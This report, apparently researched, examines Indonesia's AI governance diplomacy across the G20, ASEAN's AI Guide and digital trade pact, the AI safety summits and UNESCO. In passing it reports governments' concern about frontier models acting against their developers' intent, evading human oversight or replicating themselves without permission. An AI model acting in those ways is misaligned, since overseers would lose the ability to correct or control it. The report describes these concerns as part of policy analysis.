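# Indonesia's diplomacy on AI governance: ASEAN, the G20, the safety summits and the United Nations

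## Who makes Indonesia's AI diplomacy, and what the 2022 G20 presidency began

Indonesia, a country of more than 280 million people, belongs to the G20 group of major economies and has the largest economy in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It builds no frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but it takes part in most of the forums where governments discuss AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2022 and 2026 those forums included the G20, ASEAN, the international AI safety summits, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly.

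Indonesia comes to these talks mainly as a customer. In a chapter of *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, edited by Nachiappan (2026), Fitriani and Pieter Pandie describe a government that wants to use AI in public services, banking and disaster response but has little prospect of leading the technology. Indonesians favour American chatbots such as ChatGPT over China's DeepSeek, while China's Huawei supplied nearly 70 percent of the core infrastructure of Indonesian telecommunications operators in 2025. Even Sahabat-AI, a Bahasa Indonesia language model launched in 2024 by the local companies Indosat and GoTo, runs on technology from the American chipmaker Nvidia and depends on partners in Singapore and India. Fitriani and Pandie cite projections that AI will add between 6.9 and 14 percent to Indonesia's GDP, but one of the two studies behind that range bears the name of Indosat, which sells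 AI. Indonesia still lacks the money for a domestic industry, and *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini* (Prayoga, 2026) reports that the digital ministry was still seeking foreign investors for AI in December 2026.

### A free and active foreign policy, in BRICS and at the door of the OECD

Indonesian diplomats call their country's foreign policy *bebas aktif*, "free and active". Mohammad Hatta, then vice-president and prime minister, set out the doctrine in 1948, when the young republic faced pressure to side with either the United States or the Soviet Union. Indonesia joins no great-power bloc ("free") but does not stand aside either ("active"), which distinguishes the doctrine from Swiss-style neutrality.

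The doctrine implies that Indonesia will join AI groups whose leading members are rivals, and will keep buying from both sides. Fitriani and Pandie, in Nachiappan's volume, find much the same and call it hedging: Indonesia draws on American companies for its AI services, on European law for its 2022 data protection act and on China for networks and data centres. They expect no change in the near term. One practical reason they give is that Huawei offers a package of infrastructure and investment that Jakarta has found hard to refuse. A country with the same dependencies but no such doctrine might behave in much the same way. The doctrine is a better guide to which forums Indonesia will join than to what it will argue for in them. Indonesia's dealings with the United States and with WAICO, the AI organisation that China initiated in 2026, are a later test of whether the doctrine predicts its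 choice of forums.

The clearest case is Indonesia's position between BRICS and the OECD. In January 2025 Indonesia became a full member of BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged. It was already a candidate to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, and had been an OECD "Key Partner" since 2007, according to the OECD's *Ministers welcome roadmap for accession discussions with Indonesia*.

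BRICS requires very little of Indonesia on AI. At their New Delhi summit in September 2026, its leaders recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for economic growth and for sustainable development for all (Zhang 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The group works through such declarations. It has no founding treaty and no committee that checks members' AI laws against a common standard. Indonesia only has to be able to endorse the text, and a text about growth and development suits a government that presents AI in the same terms at home.

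The OECD asks for a good deal more. In its *Roadmap for the OECD Accession Process of Indonesia*, the OECD (2024) lays down a sequence:

1. Indonesia submits an Initial Memorandum, a self-assessment of its laws and practices against every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members.
2. Specialist committees examine the country. Each lists the reforms it wants before it will finish its review.
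3. Once all the committees have adopted formal opinions, these go to the OECD Council as a single package.
4. Indonesia declares that it accepts the obligations of membership, and the Council decides whether to invite it in.

AI comes up twice in this process. First, the OECD adopted its 2019 AI principles as a Recommendation, one of the types of instrument that a candidate must assess itself against and accept. Recommendations are not legally binding, but members expect one another to follow them. Second, the Digital Policy Committee will look for policies that encourage investment in digital technologies and their responsible use, "in particular trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". That phrase ends one of the six bullet points in the committee's criteria, and the wider review also covers fisheries, steel and shipbuilding.

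Torres and Llewellyn (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, claim that AI governance will be among the most visible tests of Indonesia's OECD bid. Their claim calls for some caution, because the Chamber represents companies that want light and predictable AI rules in Indonesia, and the bid gives it an argument for them. Still, Indonesia has begun to report its AI policy to the OECD. In April 2026 its national contact point entered the *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies.

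Indonesia's bid to join the OECD has moved quickly. It sent its letter of intent in July 2023 and delivered its memorandum, which measures the country against 240 legal instruments in 32 chapters, in June 2025, according to a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *Airlangga submits initial memorandum to OECD affirms Indonesia's accession commitment* (2025). On that occasion, according to an OECD statement (2025), Secretary-General Mathias Cormann praised Indonesia's commitment to "align with and help shape" international standards. As a candidate, Indonesia may join the committees' open discussions but has no part in their decisions, so for now it aligns with standards more than it shapes them.

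Antara News reported in *Indonesia advances reviews across 25 policy areas in bid to join OECD* (2026) that the technical reviews for Indonesia's OECD accession, which began in September 2025, were still under way in late November 2026. Almira (2026), in *RI Akan Jadi Negara ASEAN Pertama di OECD, Proses Aksesi Capai 80%*, put progress at 80 percent and the target for membership at 2028. Membership would make Indonesia the first ASEAN country in the organisation. The percentage is hard to interpret because, under the roadmap, the OECD Council receives the committees' opinions together, so one unsatisfied committee can hold up the rest.

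Nothing in the New Delhi sentence on AI conflicts with an OECD standard. But the OECD reserves the right to consider a candidate's actions in other international forums, and describes its members as a like-minded community committed to democracy and individual liberty. A BRICS text on AI that OECD governments found hostile could therefore count against Indonesia, even if its domestic law satisfied every OECD committee. BRICS has no equivalent procedure for holding OECD membership against a country, so almost all the risk of belonging to both is to Indonesia's OECD bid.

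### Three ministries

Komdigi, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, leads on AI. It was called Kominfo (Communication and Informatics) until October 2024. Its minister, Meutya Hafid, speaks for Indonesia among ASEAN's digital ministers. In June 2026 she called on ASEAN countries to develop a common AI framework (Antara News, *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide*, 2026).

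Her deputy, Nezar Patria, has handled much of the contact with UNESCO and with UN technology officials. In 2025 he met the UNESCO Director-General and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and offered to lead a dialogue on AI rules among the developing countries of the Global South. He wanted the dialogue to produce a secretariat or a permanent forum because, he told Antara News, political statements were not enough. At home, he works on issues ranging from data centres to cyberattacks by AI agents. Komdigi was preparing regulation on such attacks in November 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

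The Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs, under Airlangga Hartarto, handles economic forums. Airlangga chairs the national team for OECD accession, and during the G20 presidency he led the "sherpa track", the negotiations among leaders' representatives that cover most subjects outside finance. At an OECD forum in June 2025, he asked the organisation for expertise on AI and data governance to help with the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a digital trade pact that ASEAN was then negotiating. This account comes from another sponsored article, The Jakarta Post's *Pushing for digital resilience Indonesia voices commitment at OECD forum* (2025).

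The Foreign Ministry represents Indonesia at the UN General Assembly, where states negotiate and vote on AI resolutions. Its diplomats came to the subject from general multilateral work, but some now treat it as a field of its own. In November 2026 Abdul Kadir Jailani, a career diplomat, argued in his essay *Global AI governance as the new frontier of diplomacy* that foreign policy needs a strategic vision for gaining the benefits of AI and limiting its risks.

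These boundaries are loose. The foreign minister attends meetings of Airlangga's OECD team, and both Komdigi and the Coordinating Ministry deal with ASEAN. Fitriani and Pandie note in Nachiappan's volume that no single authority leads on AI domestically and that mandates overlap.

The two ministries, whose roles overlap, emphasise different things abroad. In 2025 Nezar Patria urged developing countries to form a joint position on digital sovereignty and present it to the large technology companies. That same year Airlangga proposed harmonising digital standards with the best practices of the OECD, to which most developing countries do not belong. A government can pursue both aims, and doing so fits the free and active doctrine. But an OECD standard on data or AI may limit how far a state can favour domestic providers or keep data within its borders, and the two ministries would then have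 to settle which of them speaks for Indonesia.

### The G20 presidency of 2022

Indonesia held the G20 presidency from December 2021 to November 2022. The presidency rotates yearly, and the country that holds it sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and drafts the texts. Indonesia chose the theme "Recover Together, Recover Stronger", with the pandemic in mind, and made digital transformation one of its three priorities, alongside global health and the energy transition. Kominfo chaired the Digital Economy Working Group, which handled the digital priority. The G20 had upgraded the group from a task force the year before.

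The group worked on three subjects. The first was connectivity. Indonesia promoted "people-centred" digital connectivity, the idea that a network succeeds only if people can afford it and know how to use it. According to a background study from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, only 63 percent of the world's population was online in 2021.

On digital skills and literacy, Indonesia introduced a toolkit that governments can use to measure them. It also introduced collections of policies for advanced training and for bringing women, rural people, the elderly and small firms into the digital economy.

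The third subject, cross-border data flows, was the most contentious because it involves national law. Since Japan's presidency in 2019, the G20 had used the formula "data free flow with trust", meaning that data should cross borders freely as long as privacy, security and intellectual property remain protected. Indonesia proposed making the formula more specific through the principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency.

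The digital ministers met in Bali on 1 September 2022 but failed to agree on a declaration because they were divided over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several members wanted to condemn the war and its effects on the digital economy, while others replied that the working group had no mandate to discuss geopolitics. Johnny G. Plate, the Indonesian minister who chaired the meeting, therefore issued a Chair's Summary, which the presidency called the Bali Package. One part records the conflicting views on Ukraine, and a longer part sets out what the ministers had agreed on the three subjects (G20, 2022).

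A Chair's Summary ranks below a ministerial declaration because it is issued on the chair's authority alone. Neither is legally binding. The difference matters mostly to later negotiators, who can cite a declaration as settled language but can expect an argument if they cite a summary. Plate tried to give the summary more weight by inviting comments from all members and stating in his covering letter that they had broadly reached consensus on every substantive issue.

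The Bali Package mentions AI only twice in 31 paragraphs and three annexes. In paragraph 20, the ministers note a growing demand for workers "adept at utilizing emerging technologies" and list AI first, followed by big data analytics, distributed ledgers, cloud computing, the internet of things and quantum computing. The annex on vulnerable groups gives AI as one example of the subjects in which some G20 members help small firms train their staff. Both passages treat AI as something for workers to learn. The ministers do not discuss its risks or what its developers owe to the public, nor do they mention the AI principles that the G20 endorsed in 2019 and to which Indonesia is a party.

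The package comes closest to rule-making on data, where Indonesia got less than it wanted. The ministers only "note the discussion" that Indonesia had started on its three principles, which is how diplomats acknowledge a proposal without adopting it. They agreed to keep looking for common elements in their national rules to foster "future interoperability", which means letting different national rules work together without making them identical. ASEAN governments later took the same approach to AI.

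The leaders met in Bali on 15 and 16 November and did agree on a joint text. They dealt with their disagreement over Ukraine by recording that most members strongly condemned the war and that there were other views. The digital paragraphs of the *G–20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022) summarise the ministers' work on connectivity, digital divides, skills and data flows. These paragraphs refer to new technologies in general terms and contain no commitment on AI.

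Indonesia came out of its G20 year with a way of framing technology rather than an AI policy. In this framing, the main danger is that poorer countries and people will be left without access or skills. Meutya Hafid applied it to AI in her June 2026 appeal, which tied a common ASEAN framework to closing the digital divide. But Indonesia inherited much of the framing. In the Bali Package, the ministers trace the G20's work on digital skills to the Chinese presidency of 2016, and the Indonesian chair thanks China for its 2022 proposals on digital skills and literacy.

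The presidency may have had more effect on how Kominfo worked. Its officials had spent a year running a negotiation on digital policy, with the OECD and UN agencies drafting the background papers, and had preserved agreement on the substance while members argued over the war in Ukraine. They had little time to apply this experience to AI while Indonesia held the presidency. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the presidency's last day, and in 2023 Indonesia chaired ASEAN.

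## How ASEAN's AI guide was made, and Indonesia's part in it

Officials drafted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2023, when Indonesia chaired ASEAN. The Guide is a voluntary handbook for companies and governments, and the region's first common text on how to govern AI. Although Indonesia was chair, the evidence suggests that Singapore steered it. Indonesia's main digital project that year was a trade agreement in which AI is a minor topic.

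### Who chaired what

ASEAN's yearly chair hosts the leaders' summits, but the digital ministers meet separately, early in the year, under their own chair. The Philippines chaired their February 2023 meeting, with Singapore as vice-chair, and Singapore chaired the February 2024 meeting, with Thailand as vice-chair. Indonesia held neither post while the Guide was being prepared.

ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2025 had proposed regional guidance on AI governance and ethics before Indonesia became chair. The digital ministers took this up on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. In their joint statement, they noted the completion of a study of AI in the region and "welcomed the development" of a guide that year (ASEAN, 2023).

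Drafting was under way by June, when Reuters spoke to five officials with direct knowledge of it for a story published in The Jakarta Post as *ASEAN to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). Three sources said Singapore was leading the talks. Singapore's communications ministry described a more modest role, saying that as the next chair of the digital ministers, it would develop the Guide with the other members.

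The Guide's content supports the Reuters account. Its governance framework has the same four parts as the 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. ASEAN also refers readers to Singapore's self-assessment guide for companies, its AI testing framework and a certificate course from the Singapore Computer Society. Three of the six case studies are Singaporean, including two from the Singapore government. The only Indonesian case is Gojek, a Jakarta company that runs a ride-hailing, delivery and payments app.

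The ministers endorsed the Guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024, at a meeting chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. They also welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance, which would begin work on generative AI, according to ASEAN's joint statement (2024). MDDI's *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024) reports that Kominfo signed a memorandum of understanding with its Singaporean counterpart at the officials' meeting beforehand. But the ministers' joint statements of 2023 and 2024 do not mention an Indonesian proposal on AI. Indonesia's clear contribution was its consent, which mattered because ASEAN decides by consensus and any member could have held up the Guide.

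### Indonesia's summits and the digital trade pact

Indonesia hosted two ASEAN summits in 2023. At Labuan Bajo in May, the leaders adopted a declaration against human trafficking that exploits technology, according to the chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2023). The chairman's statement from the Jakarta summit in September (ASEAN, 2023) has 164 paragraphs, none of which mentions AI or the Guide. The leaders singled out two digital projects for completion that year: a framework for rural logistics and a trial of the cross-border data flows that self-driving cars would need.

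It seems more likely that the Guide was absent because AI governance was a matter for the digital ministers, and Indonesia saw no reason to raise it higher, than because the Guide was still a draft in September. The leaders did look forward to other unfinished documents, including guidelines for governments on combating fake news.

Indonesia gave far more prominence to the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a pact meant to align digital trade rules across the region. *ASEAN digital connectivity under Indonesian chairmanship*, an opinion article in The Jakarta Post (2023), lists the digital economy among the chairmanship's priorities and presents DEFA as ASEAN's commitment to it. The ASEAN Economic Community Council launched the negotiations in Jakarta on 3 September 2023. Two days later, ASEAN's leaders welcomed the launch in a separate statement (ASEAN, 2023) and aimed to finish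 the negotiations by the end of 2025. Indonesia had inherited this project too, since the economic ministers had committed to such an agreement in 2021.

DEFA differs from the Guide in its legal force. *10th ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue unpacks world's first regionwide framework agreement* (2023), from Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI), describes it as legally binding. But the negotiating framework (ASEAN, 2023) lists nine subjects, including electronic payments, digital identity, data flows and competition, and mentions AI only in the eighth, "cooperation on emerging topics". There, AI is an example of a technology on which governments should set up ways to coordinate their standards and regulations. A binding duty to cooperate on AI regulation would still leave each government free to decide what its regulation contains.

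In June 2026, almost six months after the target date, DEFA had yet to take effect. *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication Marketing-Interactive, still called it "proposed". That month Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's digital minister, said that ASEAN's digital economy was worth about $300 billion and could reach $2 trillion by 2030 if members implemented the agreement. ASEAN makes a smaller claim in the negotiating framework, where it expects DEFA to help double the digital economy's potential value in 2030 from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Half of the $2 trillion would therefore come without the agreement.

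### How the Guide works

The Guide covers what ASEAN calls "traditional" AI, such as systems that predict, classify or recommend, and it leaves purely military systems aside. It is mainly for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. ASEAN sets out seven principles for them:

- **Transparency and explainability:** tell people when AI is involved in a decision and what factors led to the result.
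- **Fairness and equity:** test systems regularly for bias and correct what the tests find.
- **Security and safety:** protect systems against attack, and make sure that a person can step in, or the system can disengage, before it does harm.
- **Human-centricity:** design for people's benefit, avoid manipulative interfaces and consider the effect on jobs.
- **Privacy and data governance:** obey data protection law and collect only the data the system needs.
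- **Accountability and integrity:** answer for the system's decisions, and document and correct its errors.
- **Robustness and reliability:** test that the system performs consistently, including with unexpected inputs.

Some of the advice is specific. For example, when a model is too opaque for anyone to explain how it reaches its decisions, a deployer can instead explain the effect of those decisions, or show that the model consistently produces the same result when given the same situation.

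The governance framework turns the principles into tasks for a company. The first part, on internal structures, covers who approves an AI system and when staff should refer a risky one to a higher body such as an ethics board. The second sets how much control people should keep over the system's decisions. The third, on operations management, follows a system from defining the problem through data collection, modelling and testing to monitoring after release. The last covers communication with customers and employees, including whether users can opt out. An annex turns much of this into a questionnaire.

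The second part contains the Guide's central method. A company estimates how probable it is that the system will harm someone and how severe the harm would be. It should consider effects on people's lives and livelihoods, how many people the system affects, whether they can reverse the harm or obtain redress, and whether human involvement is practical at all. In high-speed trading, for instance, nobody could approve each transaction. The company then chooses one of three arrangements:

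| Arrangement | Who decides | ASEAN's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The system recommends and a person decides | A doctor using AI to help diagnose a patient |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system acts, and a person supervises and can intervene | A driver who must stay ready to take the wheel |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts with no option of human override | An algorithm that recommends products |

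An AI system may run with minimal human intervention if the probability and severity of harm are both low, but a person should make the decisions if both are high. ASEAN also warns that people may become so used to approving a system's output that they stop checking it.

The guide is less clear about medium risk. Its diagram has four boxes, one for each combination of high or low severity and high or low probability. It defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, which covers three of the boxes, and minimal risk covers the fourth. That leaves no box for medium risk, which calls for either full or supervisory control. A company can fit medium risk in by treating the two axes as sliding scales, but ASEAN gives no thresholds and leaves each sector to define harm.

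The Gojek case study shows which questions the method can settle. Gojek uses AI to identify customers who are likely to use the app more if they get a discount, and to allocate discounts within a fixed budget. The case study covers testing, monitoring and the division of responsibilities, but contains no risk rating, so the rating below is an illustration.

A customer whom the model overlooks pays the normal price. The loss is small and the company can easily correct it with a later discount, so severity is low. Mistakes may be common, but few cause serious harm, so probability is also low. The method points to human-out-of-the-loop, which matches ASEAN's own example of recommendation algorithms. The rating would have to rise if the model systematically gave worse prices to a vulnerable group.

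Gojek keeps people somewhat more involved than this. Its campaign managers set the budgets and types of discount, and alert the data scientists if the model's performance changes. No one approves each coupon, but people supervise the campaign as a whole.

Gojek also uses AI to detect fraud, where the answer could be very different. If a fraud model could suspend a driver's account, a false alarm would cost the driver income, perhaps for days, and an appeal might come too late to recover it. The severity of the harm would be high, and so would its probability if false alarms were frequent. A member of staff should then make the decision, with the model's output as one piece of evidence. ASEAN's Indonesian example thus concerns one of the company's less risky uses of AI. It also leaves the company to judge its own risk, with no outside body to check whether it has rated a serious harm as minor.

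### The dispute over voluntary rules

Critics of the Guide object mainly to its lack of enforcement. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and a government that endorsed it need not change any law. ASEAN states that adoption is voluntary and that the Guide does not replace existing or future legislation. The working group's task is to advise countries that "wish to adopt components" of it.

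A related objection is that governments can endorse the same principles and still write incompatible rules. This had already happened with personal data, which most consumer AI systems depend on. The Guide lists separate data protection laws or decrees in six member states, dating from 2010 to 2023. On AI, Indonesia has issued an ethics circular and drafted regulations, while Singapore has been exploring labels describing what an AI app is and is not designed to do.

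Hafid made much the same complaint in June 2026. She said a large technology company that wants to enter ASEAN has to talk to "11 countries with 11 sets of the rules", according to Marketing-Interactive. (The Guide was written for ten members, and Timor-Leste has since become the eleventh.) She was arguing for her own proposal, so she had reason to stress the problem. Still, more than two years after the ministers endorsed the Guide, an ASEAN minister did not regard the bloc's rules as aligned.

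Defenders of the voluntary approach answer that ASEAN's members are too unequal for a common law. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* contrasts the Guide with the European Union's AI Act and argues that a light touch suits countries with different levels of digital readiness and institutional capacity. The Council represents American companies, which would bear much of the cost of stricter rules, but that interest does not invalidate its point about capacity. A law that requires audits of AI systems achieves little in a country with no one qualified to carry them out, and compliance costs weigh most on small firms. ASEAN concedes in the Guide that a dedicated ethics board may be too much for a smaller company.

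The defenders also argue that AI changes quickly and treaties are slow to amend. If ASEAN had made the Guide binding in February 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, its members would have committed themselves to a text that left generative AI for later. Because the Guide is voluntary, they could revise it without asking any parliament to ratify the change.

DEFA weakens the argument from capacity. The same unequal governments agreed to negotiate a binding agreement on digital trade, and planned from the start to make it "structurally flexible" according to each member's readiness. They could have done the same for AI, with a few common duties and longer deadlines for the members that needed them. Unequal capacity is a good reason not to impose identical rules on everyone at once, but it does not explain why there should be no binding rules at all. More likely, the governments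 did not want to commit themselves so early. The argument from timing is stronger, although it weakens as governments write national laws anyway.

### Generative AI and the call for a common framework

ASEAN dealt with the most obvious gap in 2025 by supplementing the Guide with a document on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In the 2024 text, ASEAN had already named six groups of risks: human-like systems that make mistakes, false information, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, loss of privacy, and the spread of existing biases. It had also called for guidance on how people can tell AI-generated content from authentic material, and on how the companies involved should share responsibility.

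Shared responsibility matters a great deal to Indonesia. For example, a Jakarta bank that builds a customer service assistant on an American model can test the answers, limit what the assistant does and tell customers they are talking to a machine, but it cannot inspect the model's training data or correct a fault in the model. Sensible guidance would assign those tasks to the developer. But the supplement, like the Guide, is voluntary, so the bank would have to get the developer to agree to them by contract.

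Indonesia then asked for something more ambitious, a common ASEAN framework for AI governance. Hafid called for it at the Asia Economic Summit in Jakarta on 17 June 2026, basing it on three principles, "sovereign, interoperable, and trusted". Antara News explains "sovereign" as national control over data, computing capacity and AI models, "interoperable" as open standards and recognition across borders, and "trusted" as shared safeguards in line with ASEAN's existing AI principles.

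Her reasons went beyond the digital divide. She warned that the cost of committing fraud was approaching zero, that deepfakes cross borders freely, and that whoever controls the region's data could shape its future. She also feared that global models that do not learn local languages and values would erode ASEAN's identity. Indonesia was still concerned about access, as it had been in its G20 year, but it now also worried about crime and dependence on foreign companies.

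Accounts of the speech leave out whether the framework would be binding, who would draft it and by when, and whether it would replace the Guide, extend it or become part of DEFA. Whether it would be binding matters most. If Hafid wants fewer than 11 sets of rules, governments will have to change their laws, and another voluntary document would not oblige them to do that any more than the Guide does.

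The first two principles can also conflict. UCARE.AI, the only Singaporean company among the Guide's case studies, predicts hospital bills from patient data. Suppose it wanted to sell this service to a hospital in Jakarta. An interoperable system might allow Indonesia to accept the results of safety tests carried out in Singapore, but a strict reading of sovereignty would require the patient data to stay in Indonesia. The company could satisfy both by running its model on Indonesian servers. If Indonesia also insisted on control over the model, the company might not offer the service at all. The three principles don't settle how much control each government may require, so a common framework would have to.

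Singapore's Josephine Teo, who spoke at the same event, came closest to replying. She agreed that countries should be able to use AI on their own terms, but questioned whether this required them to build and own every part of it. She thought governments should choose suppliers for their performance, price, security and resilience, regardless of country. She compared digital rules to civil aviation, in which each country runs its own airports but planes can fly between them because governments have agreed on technical standards.

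Marketing-Interactive presents the two ministers as largely in agreement, and they did agree on interoperability. Hafid also described sovereignty as control at home combined with the confidence to cooperate. But she wanted Indonesia to keep more of the economic value of AI and stressed access to critical data, while Teo emphasized freedom to choose among suppliers. Singapore is already a hub for the region's technology business and gains from open markets. Indonesia has a larger population and more reason to use access to its market and data as leverage.

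ASEAN as a body has been less forthcoming. Hafid made her appeal at a conference, where no other government had to accept or reject it. Neither Antara News nor *Indonesia presses for common Asean AI governance framework* (2026), in Malaysia's The Star, mentions an ASEAN decision or a commitment from another member. The digital ministers still need a draft to negotiate, and agreement may be harder now that ASEAN's members have split over joining the China-initiated WAICO.

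## What Indonesia signed at Bletchley, and what UNESCO found at home

The ASEAN Guide deals with everyday uses of AI. Since November 2023, Indonesia has also taken part in talks on the risk that the most capable models will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Those talks began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Indonesia agreed to the summit's declaration, but there and at later summits its delegates spoke mostly about fraud, jobs and access for poorer countries. Meanwhile, UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, examined how ready Indonesia was to govern AI at home.

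### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were the only ASEAN members among them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records only that those attending "agreed to" the text, though people often call the countries signatories.

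*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term "frontier AI" to some dangerous specialised systems as well as to general-purpose models. The signatories thought such models could do great harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase means that a model might act against the wishes of the people who built it or use it, and that they might be unable to correct it.

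The governments consider these risks hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The signatories want to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, supported by an international research network. Each country is also to develop its own risk-based policies, which may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

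The Declaration is not binding. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set no policy deadlines, create no secretariat and assign no one to check what signatories do. They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier model developers, none of which are Indonesian. Indonesia could therefore agree to it without changing a law or spending any money.

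### Patria's agenda at the summit

Nezar Patria, then deputy minister at Kominfo, led the Indonesian delegation. He thanked Britain for organising the first international forum on AI safety. Antara News (2023) reported his warnings about more familiar dangers: faulty algorithms, human bias, and especially deepfakes, phishing, copyright disputes, job losses and threats to data privacy. A second Antara News article (2023) reported his proposals for cooperation among developing countries ("South-South cooperation") and for the transfer of AI technology to them.

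| Subject | Governments in the Declaration | Patria at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive content | Note unforeseen risks from AI that can manipulate or generate it | Warns of deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | List it among their main concerns about frontier models | Warns of phishing |
| Bias and privacy | Agree that both need attention | Warns of both |
| Jobs and copyright | Mention employment as a field that already uses AI, and leave out copyright | Warns of job losses and copyright disputes |
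| Developing countries | Welcome policies that could help them build capacity | Asks for technology transfer and for global companies to work with local ones |
| Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Warn of both | Neither appears in Antara's two reports |

The Declaration covers both deepfakes and the digital divide, but Patria made these concerns central, while the other governments had mentioned them only in passing. He had an obvious local reason for this emphasis. Indonesia was three and a half months from a general election, and his ministry had already warned that people could abuse AI during the campaign.

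Indonesia can fight phishing and deepfakes with its own police, online platform rules and school lessons, but it can reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model only by influencing developers abroad or the governments that regulate them.

Patria also asked for communiqués on AI safety that all countries could help to write. The participants agreed to the Declaration on the summit's first day, which suggests that negotiators had settled most of it beforehand. He thought more countries would attend if the summit became a global platform like the UN or the G20, and he wanted a permanent forum to discuss the progress and behaviour of AI. The UN's later dialogue on AI partly met that wish.

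### From Seoul to "safety by design"

Indonesia also endorsed statements at the next two summits, neither of them legally binding. At Seoul in May 2024 it joined a ministerial statement that covered frontier risks in more detail than the Declaration, including models that evade human oversight or replicate themselves without permission. In February 2025 it joined the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The Paris statement emphasised access, employment and the environment, which was closer to what Patria had asked for at Bletchley.

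Meutya Hafid, the digital minister, represented President Prabowo Subianto in Paris. Afterwards Patria told reporters that several countries, some of them in ASEAN, had asked about Indonesia's UNESCO assessment, according to Antara News' *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris* (2025). He said little about frontier models.

The AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026 suited this approach even better. Indonesia joined other Global South countries in calling for AI to serve as a public good. Patria argued that AI's benefits were unevenly distributed and that infrastructure was no longer enough. More than 80 percent of Indonesians were online, and he wanted "meaningful access", by which he meant technology that solves problems in health, education and local business.

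*Indonesia Joins Global South, Pushes AI as a Public Good* (2026), from Indonesia's state radio, RRI, reports Patria's remarks alongside those of Togo, which emphasised training and stronger public institutions, and Egypt, which wanted national control over data and rules that protect the public. It calls Indonesia a "bridge country" between diverse interests but gives no example of two governments that Indonesia brought together. It also does not report whether Indonesia endorsed the summit's declaration, so it is better evidence of what Patria argued than of what Indonesia agreed to.

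In June 2026 Hafid came closer to the summits' original subject when she met Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has become a leading voice on the dangers of advanced AI. Discussing the meeting afterward, she stressed that regulation is important for reducing AI's risks, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026).

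On 7 October, at a press conference on Indonesia's child-protection rules for online services, she commented on the debate about whether to slow AI down. Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026) reports that she said Indonesia agreed "not necessarily with slowing down AI itself" but with a more cautious approach, which she called "safety by design". She said developers should build security and ethical safeguards into a model from the beginning and take the time this requires.

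Her position is less of a compromise than it sounds, because requiring developers to reduce a model's risks before releasing it will delay some models if that work takes time. She rejected a general slowdown, in which developers would hold back whether or not they had finished their safety work. Her position leaves open how much time is enough, who decides, and what happens if a company releases its model anyway. Antara's reporter mentions cyberweapons and AI beyond its developers' control as part of the wider debate, but does not attribute either concern to Hafid. Still, her call for caution before release goes further than Patria's appeal in 2023 for developers to plan ahead and users to have good intentions.

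### Who would check the models

A government can judge whether a model is safe by design only if it can test the model or trust someone who has. Britain set up a public institute to do this testing at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods and test models together. Its founding members included Singapore and Kenya but not Indonesia. Indonesia's lack of a frontier AI industry does not explain its absence, since Kenya builds no frontier models either.

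Indonesia took part in the scientific work that followed Bletchley. Hammam Riza, of the Indonesian AI research and industry association KORIKA, represented the country on the panel that advised Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's members commented on a survey of the evidence but did not test models.

Indonesia does not appear to have its own AI testing institute. UNESCO's assessment, completed in 2024, recommended a national AI agency to coordinate policy and set standards, not to evaluate frontier models. Antara's reports on Hafid's October remarks and on Patria's September 2026 speech about the national AI roadmap mention no testing body. For now, Indonesia probably has to rely on what developers disclose and on what foreign institutes and independent evaluators publish. Joining the international network would be cheaper than building a laboratory able to test every major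 model, but Indonesia would still need some specialists of its own to take part.

### How the UNESCO assessment worked

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit. It covers much more than frontier models, including data governance, the environment, gender, education, research and health. UNESCO says 194 states back it. It is not a treaty, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

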